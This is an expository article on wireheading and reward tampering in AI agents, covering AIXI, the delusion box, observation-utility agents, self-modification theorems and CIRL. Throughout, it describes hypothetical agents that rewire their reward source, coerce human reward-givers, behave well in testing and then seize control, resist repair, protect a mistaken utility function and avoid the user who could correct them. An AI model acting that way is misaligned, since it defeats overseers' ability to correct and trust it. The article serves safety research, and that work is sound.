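# Observation-utility agents and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: removing the incentive to manipulate a utility subsystem

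## Agents that can alter their own score

An observation-utility agent is an artificial decision-maker that judges every plan with the utility function (its rule for valuing outcomes) it has when it chooses. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, extends this design to a machine that must learn what the person it works for values. Both designs come from AI safety research and address a problem with the usual way of giving a machine a goal, which is to send it a numerical score and build it to seek high scores. If such a machine plans well enough, the easiest way for it to get a high score may be to tamper with the equipment that computes the score.

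### Rewards, expected values and AIXI

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines an *agent* as a system that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle the agent produces an *action* and the environment returns a *perception*, which consists of an *observation*, such as a camera image, and a numerical *reward*. An agent that plays chess might receive a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The *interaction history* is the record of all actions and perceptions so far. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that builds agents to collect as much reward as possible over time.

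The agent cannot be sure what will follow an action, so it uses *expected values*. It calculates these by multiplying the reward in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the products. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns −1, a chess agent that wins 80 per cent of its games and loses the rest has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per game.

A *utility function* is more general than a reward. It assigns a value to a possible history or state of the world, without requiring the agent to receive a signal. For example, a position in which the agent has checkmated its opponent can have utility 1 whether or not anyone sends the agent a reward.

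AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward maximizer, picks the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards, assuming it will also choose as well as possible in every later cycle. To calculate probabilities, it considers every computer program that might be generating its perceptions and discards those that contradict the history. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the whole definition in one line. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it serves here as a limiting case. When a planner this good does something its designers did not want, the objective is the first place to look for the fault.

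That objective can be replaced. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) generalize AIXI from reward sums to a wider class of utility functions over interaction histories. They then have to decide how to value a hypothesis that stops predicting partway through a history.

### The reward in a box

Suppose the designers of the chess agent put the calculation of reward in a box beside the board. A camera watches the pieces, a program works out who has won, and a wire carries the reward to the agent. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use a chess case like this one to show what changes as the agent becomes more capable. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, since it can find no other way to get a reward of 1. A more intelligent agent also predicts the effects of modifying the equipment.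 If honest play has an expected reward of 0.6 and rewiring the box to always send 1 has an expected reward of 1, an agent that picks the action with the highest expected reward will prefer rewiring to playing chess, even though every part of the system is working as designed.

AIXI's formalism places the agent outside the environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to a person playing a video game through a controller. But the box and the programmer who might press a reward button are both inside the environment, so the programs AIXI considers include descriptions of how the box works and which actions would make it send 1.

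This is *wireheading*, which means gaining a high score by interfering with the scoring process instead of doing what the score was meant to measure. The term comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a subset of reward hacking, which is the exploiting of any unintended loophole in a reward function. The paper's example of ordinary reward hacking is a robotic gripper that learned to hover between a camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. A wireheading agent interferes with how the system computes or observes rewards.

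In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) worked out roughly when an AIXI-like agent would start tampering with its own inputs. They imagine a *delusion box*, a device between the agent and the rest of the world that lets the agent rewrite its inputs, including its reward, which runs from 0 to 1. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the device existing, and r the average reward it would earn by leaving the device alone. Programming the device to report a reward of 1 forever is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), which assumes that the agent would earn the maximum reward in a world without the device. Tampering is therefore worth more when P > 1/(2 − r). An agent that averages 0.5 would tamper, at the latest, when it is two-thirds sure that the device exists, and one that averages 0.9 when it is about 91 per cent sure.

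Toy programs behave the same way. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a gridworld, a small simulated world of square cells, where the designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area and leave rocks out of it. Two adjustable numbers set the reward for each diamond and each rock, and the agent can switch either number between −1 and +1 by stepping on a tile. The optimal standard reinforcement learner sets both to +1 and collects both diamonds and rocks. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a tile that replaces every later reward with a number of about 10^16. The programmers put the exploits into both worlds on purpose, so these examples illustrate the logic but don't show how often trained systems look for such exploits, which is an empirical question.

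Drug addicts tend to die young, and an agent that hacks its own reward might too. Hutter guessed in 2012 that AIXI would probably not hack its reward system, since death would make its long-term reward small, though he also pointed to Ring and Orseau's analysis. Unlike a human drug user, their reinforcement learner can fix its reward at the maximum and still receive all other information about the world, so it can look after itself. In a simplified case where the environment can overwrite the agent's program, Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal reward maximizer acts exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its program intact. I think such an agent would therefore have a reason to resist repair.

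The designers also can't count on the agent to work out that the reward stands for winning at chess. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealized agent that learns about its goal from what it observes, and finds that the agent can never tell whether the goal is the reward signal or what the signal represents. "A won game is good" and "a large number arriving is good" fit the training record equally well. If the agent then tampers with the box, a large number does arrive, and no observation can refute the conclusion that the number was the goal.

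### Why guards and penalties leave the motive in place

Demski and Garrabrant consider the natural steps designers could take to protect the box: build it into the agent, make it intelligent enough to work out what rewards people would want to give, and have it punish any attempt to modify it. They conclude that an agent that understands the situation will still have a motive to take control of the box.

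The chess case shows why. Suppose a failed attempt at rewiring gives the agent a reward of −10. An attempt that succeeds with probability p then has an expected reward of p − 10(1 − p), which exceeds the 0.6 from honest play once p is above about 96.4 per cent. Raising the penalty to 100 moves the threshold to about 99.6 per cent. The penalty makes the agent more cautious, but controlling the box still yields more reward than honest play, so the agent gains by looking for safer ways to do it. The penalty also comes from the box, so it applies only while the box works, and a plan that disables the penalty first never incurs it.

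Designers also cannot list in advance every action they would need to punish, because the agent keeps getting smarter while the reward circuit stays the same (Demski, 2018, *Stable Pointers to Value II*). Good behaviour in testing is weak reassurance, since a system that plans to take control after deployment has an incentive to behave as intended until then.

If a person replaces the box as the source of reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) warns. The paper also considers making the reward function itself an agent that searches for cases where the system reports a high reward but a human would give a low one. This checker would have to be more powerful, in a somewhat subtle sense, than the agent it checks. That requirement is awkward if the aim is to delegate to something smarter than any available overseer.

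### Using a utility function and mentioning it

There are two ways to build a utility module into an agent, and they differ much like the two sides of philosophers' distinction between mentioning a word and using it. The sentence "'snow' has four letters" mentions the word "snow," while "snow is cold" uses it to talk about the weather. One kind of agent maximizes the module's future output, so it treats the module as an object in the world whose output it can predict and change. The other kind scores each plan by running the plan's predicted future through the module as it is now.

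Everitt and Hutter write the difference down for an agent that acts once. Let P(s | a) be the probability that action a leads to state s, and P(r | s) the probability of receiving reward r in that state. For a reward maximizer, the value of an action is

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · P(r | s) · r,

summed over all states and rewards. For an agent with utility function u it is

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(s),

and the reward signal has disappeared. In the chess case, rewiring the box makes r = 1 almost certain, which is all the reward maximizer's formula registers. It does nothing to the pieces on the board, and u looks at the pieces. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that designers can try one defence after another against a reward maximizer and watch the agent work against each, whereas this change of formula makes the problem vanish.

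The incentive to manipulate disappears only if the utility function u measures the right things. One of Ring and Orseau's agents has a fixed goal instead of a reward, but its utility function depends only on its own observations. That agent also uses the delusion box, which lets it alter its observations, to give itself the ones that count as success.

The *easy problem of wireheading* is Demski's name for an agent's incentive to hack the system that supplies its rewards. It concerns a utility module that the designers can write down, such as a program that recognizes checkmate. If the agent evaluates plans with the current module, it has no incentive to change the module's later output.

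The *hard problem of wireheading* arises when designers cannot write down what they value and must use a stand-in, usually a human or a process that measures what the human likes. The agent may then do well by manipulating the stand-in. For example, if a drug made people care only about taking it, an agent that had correctly located value in human preferences could make its job easier by giving them the drug. Demski and Garrabrant, who give this example, suggest that this too may be a kind of use/mention mistake, but add that recognizing it as one does not obviously lead to a solution.

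### Inferring what someone wants

If nobody can write the utility function down, the agent has to learn it, usually by Bayesian updating. The agent starts with a *prior*, a probability for each candidate utility function before it sees the evidence. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if a given candidate were the true one. Multiplying prior by likelihood, then rescaling so the results add up to 1, gives the *posterior*. Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks, and then sees the owner carry a diamond home. If a diamond-lover would do that 90 per cent of the time and a rock-lover 20 per cent, the products are 0.45 and 0.10, and the probability of diamonds rises from 50 to about 82 per cent. *Inverse reinforcement learning* applies this kind of inference to behaviour in general. It infers the goals that would explain observed behaviour, whereas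 ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that maximises a given reward. The likelihood is then a model of the human, for example one in which people choose better actions more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. Everitt and Hutter warn that the most straightforward versions are still vulnerable to wireheading, because an agent may alter its sensory input until the evidence favours a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

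Demski's 2018 post sorts designs into three groups: standard reinforcement learners, including AIXI; observation-utility agents, including CIRL; and approval-directed agents. Reinforcement learners have an incentive to manipulate their own score, and there are four competing proposals for what to build instead. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed the observation-utility agent, which scores plans with its current utility function. Tom Everitt and colleagues develop the same idea for reinforcement learning. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced CIRL in 2016, in which the machine must learn unknown human preferences while acting on the human's behalf. Stuart Armstrong and Everitt add a condition that Demski's grouping does not single out: learning should be uninfluenceable, so that the agent's actions cannot shift, in expectation, which preferences it infers. Everitt and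 colleagues count CIRL as one way of meeting that condition, so these proposals overlap. Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent takes the action a human would approve of now and does not plan ahead to win approval later.

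## First view: score plans with the present utility function

Dewey's 2011 proposal changes one term in the rule by which a reward maximizer chooses its actions. Take an agent that has to act at step k and will stop at step m. The reward-maximizing rule is

a* = argmaxₐ Σₕ P(h | p, a) · (rₖ + … + rₘ).

Here p is the agent's past, a is an action it could take now, and h is a complete history, meaning a record of every action and observation from the first step to the last. P(h | p, a) is the probability that the agent assigns to that history if it takes action a. The bracket adds up the rewards that arrive in h from step k onwards. Σₕ sums over all possible histories, which gives the expected total reward, and argmaxₐ selects the action for which that total is highest. Dewey's observation-utility rule is

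a* = argmaxₐ Σₕ P(h | p, a) · U(h),

where U(h) is the value that the agent's utility function assigns to the complete history.

This is the distinction between mentioning and using a utility module, now applied to whole histories instead of single states.

Suppose a robot has ten steps in which to sort parcels. It can sort one parcel per step, and a module inside it reports 1 for each. The robot could instead spend the first step rewriting the module, which would then report 100 in each of the nine remaining steps while the robot sorted nothing. An agent that scores plans by adding up predicted reports gives tampering 900 and sorting 10, so it tampers. If the agent instead scores plans with its present utility function, which counts sorted parcels, tampering gets 0 and sorting gets 10, so it sorts. It still predicts that the rewritten module would report a total of 900, but it doesn't use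 those reports to score the plan.

The reward maximizer would tamper for much less, since any false report above 10/9 (about 1.11) per step is enough. The other agent would not tamper for a false report of any size. Even a plan to rewrite the module and then return to sorting scores lower under the present utility function, because the agent would sort nine parcels instead of ten.

That last comparison depends on tampering using up a step. If rewriting took no steps and the robot expected to keep sorting afterwards, the present function would score both plans at 10. It is less clear that the robot would keep sorting, because it might then be choosing its actions with the rewritten module.

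An observation-utility agent computes a number itself from a predicted history, while the other design predicts a number that a device will send. The word "reward" doesn't capture this difference, because anyone can describe an observation-utility agent as a reward maximizer by defining a reward that equals U(h) at the last step and zero before it.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea is older than Dewey's equation. *Optimal Agents* (Hay, 2005), a set of slides for a talk, starts from a variable in the world that people want to influence, such as the temperature of a room over time or the state of the whole universe for the next T years. In one toy example, a robot looks for a pet, and the utilities are 10 for a turtle, 5 for a cat, 0 for no pet and −10 for a spider. A search with a 60 per cent chance of a turtle and a 40 per cent chance of a spider has an expected utility of 2. A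 search with an 80 per cent chance of a cat, a 15 per cent chance of no pet and a 5 per cent chance of a spider has an expected utility of 3.5, so the robot should choose the second search even though a turtle is the best pet.

Reward-based agents are the special case in which the variable is the agent's own sequence of rewards. Hay calls them "hedonistic" and argues that they are not what people want, because nobody judges success by how much reward a machine has received. They do what people want only as long as something in the environment firmly ties their rewards to what people care about.

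Hay also noticed a drawback of the more general design. An agent that values something in the world needs one kind of probability to predict its next input and another to infer, from everything it has done and observed, how the valued variable turned out. The agent can check each prediction against the input that follows and learn from its errors. In general it can't check the inference, because it has no direct access to the variable. A reward maximizer avoids this difficulty, since what it values is part of its input.

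A machine that can rewrite its own program needs some function to evaluate each rewrite. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may change any part of itself, but only after its search procedure has proved that switching to the new code has higher utility than keeping the old code, as measured by its present utility function. The utility of keeping the old code includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine will not accept a small improvement that rules out a larger one. A change to the utility function has to pass the same test. A parcel-sorting Gödel machine could replace the utility function "count the parcels" with "always return 100" only if it could prove that the replacement would get more parcels sorted.

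Schmidhuber's typical utility function, however, is the expected sum of future reward inputs. A Gödel machine with that function would have a strong incentive to interfere with the inputs, even though it would have no reason to rewrite the function. Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's design would not stop an agent from using their delusion box.

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues suggest that Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of an agent altering its own reward function. They call the solution *current-reward-function optimization*. Let R(Sₜ; Θₜ) be the reward for state Sₜ at time t, where Θₜ is the reward function's settings at that time. A standard reinforcement learner at time k maximizes the expected sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times t. A current-reward-function agent instead maximizes the expected sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). It scores every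 future state with the settings installed at time k, so changing the settings later cannot raise the score of a plan made at time k.

### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Stephen Omohundro argued informally in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to protect their goals, since a goal is more likely to be met if later versions of the system still pursue it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the argument and looked for cases where it fails. At each step, the agent in their model chooses an action and the utility function it will have at the next step. In a variant, it chooses its next policy, the rule that maps its history to actions, instead of its next utility function. The model deliberately overstates what real systems could do by letting the agent make any modification at any time, so that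 if this agent chooses not to modify itself, a less capable one should make the same choice. Everitt and colleagues judge every agent by how well it does by its original utility function, which they assume captures what the designers want.

They compare three ways of valuing a plan.

| Agent | Function that scores the future | Whose later choices the agent predicts | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
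| Hedonistic | The function it will have by then | Its present policy's (the result also holds for the modified policy's) | Sets its function to the maximum |
| Ignorant | Its present function | Its present policy's | Indifferent, so it may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present function | The modified policy's | Makes only harmless changes |

Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic versions of the parcel robot can act differently when offered the same change. Suppose the robot can change its utility function while still sorting the first parcel, and the new function gives 100 for every step whatever happens. A hedonistic robot makes the change, because it scores the future with the function it will have then. An ignorant robot expects to sort ten parcels either way, so both options score 10 and it may or may not make the change, depending on how it breaks ties. If it does, it has no further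 reason to sort, since idleness also scores 100. A realistic robot foresees that after the change it could stop sorting with only one parcel done. Its present function scores that outcome 1, compared with 10 for sorting all ten parcels, so it keeps its present function.

The 2016 paper gives the example of a general-purpose agent playing chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface accepts a command that makes the agent's utility function return 1 in every situation. For a hedonistic agent, sending this command is the best possible action. If utility one step later counts γ times as much, with γ between 0 and 1, then a policy that always makes this change has the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The agent then has no interest in chess, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving and preventing anyone from restoring the old function.

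Everitt and colleagues conclude that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. Observation-utility agents meet the second condition by construction, but Dewey's formula alone does not guarantee the first. The probability P(h | p, a) must cover the agent's later actions as well as the behaviour of the world. An agent that assumes it will always act as it does now gets P wrong in exactly the cases where it can rewrite itself.

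Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had earlier avoided the problem of ties by assuming that a certain self-modifying agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, and proved that this agent would keep its policy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that this shows only that some optimal policy does not modify itself, which is true even of ignorant agents. Their theorem lets a realistic agent break ties however it likes. Every successor it chooses will still act optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually occur. The designers therefore don't need to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function, which is convenient because some changes are useful, such as a robot rewriting its code to sort the same parcels faster.

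The theorem assumes that the world's responses and the utilities do not depend on the modifications, and that the agent is perfectly rational. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the result fails without perfect rationality. The structure of the original proof suggests why. In that proof, an optimal agent picks an optimal successor, which then picks another optimal successor, and so on. If one agent in the chain chooses a poor successor, the guarantee no longer holds for any agent after it, and the poor successor makes the next choice.

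The chess agent can also still cheat by tampering with the chess program. If its utility is the reward sent by that program, a realistic agent won't alter its utility function, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will leave the program alone.

### The motive to protect a wrong function

A realistic agent's foresight makes it safe but also hard to correct. If the original utility function contains a mistake and the designers try to replace it, the agent predicts that its successor will pursue something else, scores that future with the mistaken function, and resists. Everitt, Filan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that if an agent is supposed to learn by having its function replaced as evidence comes in, it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn.

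The reward-tampering paper studies this conflict with *causal influence diagrams*, which are graphs in which arrows run from causes to effects, with special nodes for the agent's decisions and for the rewards it maximizes. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to influence something if it has a reason to do so for the sake of reward. It can have such a goal only if arrows lead from a decision through that thing to a reward. A path shows only that the influence is possible, so the method can prove that an instrumental goal is absent but not that one is present.

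In the diagram for a standard reinforcement learner, a path runs from the agent's action to the reward function and on to later rewards. Claim 1 is therefore that such an agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. An agent whose reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, for example, would gain nothing by tampering.

Current-reward-function optimization cuts the direct path, but an indirect one can remain. A change to the reward function now will change the agent's later actions, and those actions affect states that the present function cares about. The agent's preferences may also conflict from one time to the next. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into a goal area and then, after an update, push them out again to make room for diamonds. The technical term is *time-inconsistency*, and Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways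 of handling it:

- A *TI-considering* agent plans around later changes. It predicts that its future self will act on whatever function it has then.
- A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it would control all its future actions with the function it has now. Its later actions will in fact follow the later function, but the plan takes no account of this.

The claims about these agents rest on three assumptions. The first is that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if other people can inspect the function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that the agent is inclined to cooperate. The second is that the function is *uninformative* about how the world will develop. If the designers' updates reflect facts the agent doesn't know, the agent might provoke an update to see how they respond. The third is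 that rewards are *state-based*, meaning that they depend on the state of the world at a given time but not on which function is installed at that time. Without this assumption, a function could give reward for being replaced.

Claim 2 is that, under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. Claim 3 is that, assuming only privacy and state-based rewards, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the function. The agent plans as though its future self will never observe the updated function, so it has no use for the information in an update.

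The gridworld of rocks and diamonds illustrates the difference. This time the agent starts with a function that wrongly rewards rocks. One square contains the user, and when the agent steps on it, the two reward settings change to their correct values, +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock. As before, the agent can also change the settings itself.

A TI-considering agent walks around the user, leaves the switches alone and gathers rocks. Its present utility function values a rock in the goal area at 1 and a diamond at −1, and the agent can predict that meeting the user would make it collect diamonds instead. Avoiding the user is therefore the correct choice by that function. The agent has not corrupted anything and has no incentive to, but it gathers the wrong objects and avoids the only person who could correct it.

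A TI-ignoring agent plans to fetch rocks and doesn't avoid the user or touch the switches. It passes the user on the way, receives the correction, and then gathers diamonds as the designers intended.

So removing an agent's motive to corrupt its utility function can leave it with a motive to protect a wrong one. This is normal for an observation-utility agent that plans well, because it has the foresight that Everitt, Filan and colleagues recommended in 2016.

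The two papers reach nearly opposite verdicts on an agent's indifference to changes in its utility function. The ignorant agent of 2016 and the TI-ignoring agent both plan with their present function and present policy, and both are indifferent to whether their function changes. The 2016 paper treats this as a defect because it assumes that the original function is right and that any change would be harmful. In the gridworld, the original function is wrong, and the agent's indifference allows the correction. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

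Indifference also carries risks. A TI-ignoring agent leaves the switches alone because stepping on them doesn't help its plan, so it would have no reason to walk around a switch on the shortest route to a rock. It also wouldn't go out of its way to find the user. It is corrected in the gridworld because the user happens to be in its path, so designers who want the agent to receive updates must deliver them.

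Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of the reinforcement learning algorithm SARSA are naturally TI-considering and that another algorithm, Q-learning, may be naturally TI-ignoring. SARSA updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, while Q-learning uses the best available next action, whether or not the agent takes it. If these analyses are right, a designer who chooses between these algorithms for other reasons could inadvertently determine whether the system resists correction.

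### False inputs

Even a correct utility function that nobody alters depends on information about the world, which the agent can falsify. For example, a self-driving car might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. Ring and Orseau's delusion box generalizes this problem. At each step, the agent sends the box a small program, which the box runs on the next observation from the world before passing the result to the agent.

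Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau compared, the reinforcement learner and the goal-seeker both use the box. The goal-seeker can choose it even when it thinks the box is unlikely to exist, because each extra step halves the value of success. Suppose three observations in a row would count as success and reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps. The box is then the better choice if the agent's probability that it exists exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128, and possibly at lower probabilities. An agent that earns utility by predicting its inputs also uses the box, to feed itself a sequence it already knows.

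The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge. It gains utility by ruling out hypotheses about its environment, and observations it has written itself rule out very little. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But as Hibbard remarks, knowledge-seeking is a very specialized kind of utility, and designers need something they can use for other goals, such as sorting parcels.

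Dewey replied that a good utility function would discount unreliable sensors. U can do this because its input is the complete history, including the agent's actions. If the history shows the robot taping a photograph of sorted parcels over its camera, U can give the later images no weight. A plan to tape up the photograph then scores badly before the robot acts on it, because the agent evaluates the taping along with everything that follows. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker lacks this protection because its utility function does not take actions as input.

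Everitt and colleagues show that such a history-based reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably completes the task. The function gives reward only while the agent follows that policy exactly. They illustrate it with another gridworld, in which the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The function gives reward if the agent goes up one square, goes right and then stops. This is not much help, because a designer who knew the right moves in advance could program them directly. A useful function has to recognize a finished task by whatever route the agent reached it, even when the agent may have altered its own view. Dewey's reply shows that observation-utility agents are not bound to delude themselves, but designers still have to work out which histories to trust.

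Hibbard proposed a way to hand part of that work to the agent. A *model-based utility function* works in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then computes utility from the state of the model. In symbols,

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

where q is the model that best explains the history h, z is one possible sequence of the model's hidden states, and u_q(h, z) is the utility if that sequence is the true one. Hibbard explains the thought with a pair of dogs. They are out of sight, but Hibbard believes they are resting in the kitchen and is content on their behalf. The judgement rests on a mental model, which observations keep up to date, so a false view of the dogs would be no help to someone who wants them to be well.

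In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, a hidden switch is either on or off. It keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent can watch the switch or overwrite its own view of it, and its model-based utility is 1 whenever its previous action matches the switch's actual position. An agent that watches is right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, for an average of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. An agent that blinds itself averages only 0.5, so the agent has a reason to keep its view clear. If utility depended on the *observed* position instead, the agent could write observations to match its actions and score 1 every time.

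The protection depends on the value of information, so it weakens when new information has no value to the agent. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable environment no longer needs to observe it. The agent then neither gains nor loses by using the box.

Hibbard argues from examples and does not prove that a broad class of agents would avoid self-delusion. A larger difficulty is that the designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They have to describe what they care about in terms the agent can later match to something in the model. For "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the agent must find one structure that corresponds to John Smith and another to his health. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

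Model-based utility also needs an accurate model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, answers that agents with bad models will have much simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may be shot. This is a fair reply, but an accurate model is not enough. An agent could predict everything about John Smith correctly and still store his state of health in a form that the designers' function misinterprets.

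Everitt and colleagues make this condition explicit for what they call *belief-based rewards*, where the reward function takes as input the agent's belief state, its internal summary of what it knows. This prevents tampering with inputs only if the function can correctly determine from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. Otherwise the agent may seek out belief states that the function wrongly scores highly, just as other plans can exploit errors in a learned evaluator.

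The belief state must also contain the relevant facts, and whether it does depends on how the agent learns. In the gridworld with the taped pictures, a fifth picture makes all of them fall off and clears the lens. Tracking the real diamond while the view is false therefore helps the model predict future observations. If the agent could never recover a true view, tracking the diamond would not have this benefit.

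Moving utility from observations to beliefs may lead to the same conflict over correction, because the agent may now resist retraining of its beliefs. Suppose one version of the agent's model represents "90 per cent sure of state 1" as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would treat them as opposites. A TI-considering agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, or to ensure that any change to the model comes with a matching change to the reward function. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model if the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

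An agent has less incentive to cover its reward function's camera if it also needs that camera to navigate, because covering the lens would blind it. Separate cameras remove this deterrent. A history-based function doesn't protect against an agent that replaces the function, because the old one no longer affects the agent's choices once a new one is in place. Both defences are therefore needed, so the agent should score plans with its present function, and that function should evaluate histories or beliefs instead of raw observations.

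### When the designers cannot supply the function

All of this assumes that someone can write U down. For parcels that may be possible. For what people want in general it is not, and Dewey's answer was to give the agent a pool of candidate utility functions and a probability for each. The resulting *value learner* chooses by the rule

a* = argmaxₐ Σₕ P₁(h | p, a) · Σᵤ P₂(U | h) · U(h).

P₁ is the same prediction of histories as before. P₂(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given everything that happens in history h. The inner sum Σᵤ is the average of the values that the candidate functions give to h, weighted by the probability that each function is the right one.

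Consider a robot that thinks its owner is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks. In the time available, it can fetch three diamonds or four rocks. If it asks first, it has time for only two diamonds or three rocks, but it will know which to fetch. Each item of the kind the owner wants is worth 1, and the other kind is worth nothing. Fetching diamonds has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, fetching rocks 0.5 × 4 = 2, and asking first 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, so the robot asks. If it were already 82 per cent sure that the owner wanted diamonds, fetching them would be worth about 2.5 and asking about 2.2, so it would fetch them without asking. The robot needs no separate rule about when to ask, because the value of asking comes from P₂, which it applies to the whole predicted history, including the owner's answer.

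By contrast, suppose a robot simply has "diamonds" as its utility function, which will be overwritten if the owner answers "rocks". The present function assigns asking an expected value of 1, because asking leads to two diamonds half the time and none otherwise. It assigns fetching diamonds without asking a value of 3. If this robot is TI-considering, it avoids the owner, as the agent in the gridworld does.

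The value learner avoids this because its evaluation rule never changes. The inner sum gives a single number for any complete history, so the agent is still an observation-utility agent, with a weighted average as its utility function. New evidence changes the weights as the rule already specifies. The agent has no reason to modify itself to stop learning, because that would lower its expected score from 2.5 to 2.

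By the same argument, the agent does have a reason to protect P₂, the rule that sets the weights. If the designers had made a mistake in P₂, and the robot took "rocks" as evidence for diamonds, it would resist an attempt to repair P₂ just as it would resist an attempt to replace any other utility function. The histories in P₂(U | h) also contain the agent's own actions, so whether a value learner can steer what it learns depends on how the designers construct P₂.

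Dewey's equation does not specify that construction. It has a place for evidence about values, but it includes neither a person who holds those values nor a reason to treat that person's words or actions as evidence. Hay had suggested in slides that such a reason might come from putting a second agent into the environment, with a utility function that the machine must learn and carry out.

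## Second view: treat human preferences as an unknown to be learned

CIRL includes that second agent in the design. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" starts from two faults in a robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and then acts on the result. First, the robot adopts the human's reward function as its own. A robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee, and it should make coffee for them without wanting any itself. The paper fixes this by giving the robot a fixed objective, to maximize the human's reward, and letting it learn what that reward is. Second, the ordinary method assumes that people act as if they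 were alone. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible shows a watching robot very little, and the robot may not learn where to find more coffee when the tin is empty. A person trying to teach would slow down and explain, and a robot trying to learn would ask questions.

### The game

A CIRL game has eight parts. The table illustrates them with an example from the paper, in which a human and a robot make office supplies. The human makes two items, the robot then makes many more, and the game ends.

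| Part | Meaning | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples the human owns, and the round |
| Aᴴ | The human's possible actions | Make two paperclips, one of each, or two staples |
| Aᴿ | The robot's possible actions | Make 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | The new items join the stock |
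| Θ | The possible values of the preference parameter θ | Every number from 0 to 1 |
| R | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple |
| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and θ | No items yet, and every θ equally likely |
| γ | How much a reward counts if it comes one step later | 1, so later rewards count in full |

Before play begins, the starting state and θ are drawn from a probability distribution P₀, which both players know. Only the human sees θ, which stays the same for the whole game, whatever either player does. In each round the players see the state, choose their actions and observe each other's actions (in the office-supplies game they take turns). The fixed θ is a strong assumption, since people's preferences can change, sometimes because of the machines that serve them.

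The human's policy takes θ and the history of states and actions, while the robot's policy takes only the history. Formally, both players receive the human's reward in every round, but the robot's policy has no input for it, so the robot never sees a score that it could try to raise. Sharing the reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though neither appears in the objective.

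### Why the robot's belief is enough

Planning for two players with different information is usually very hard, because each has to reason about what the other has seen. For such games, the time needed to find the best pair of policies can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. CIRL is easier because the only private information is θ, which the human knows. Both players see every state and action, so the human also knows everything the robot knows.

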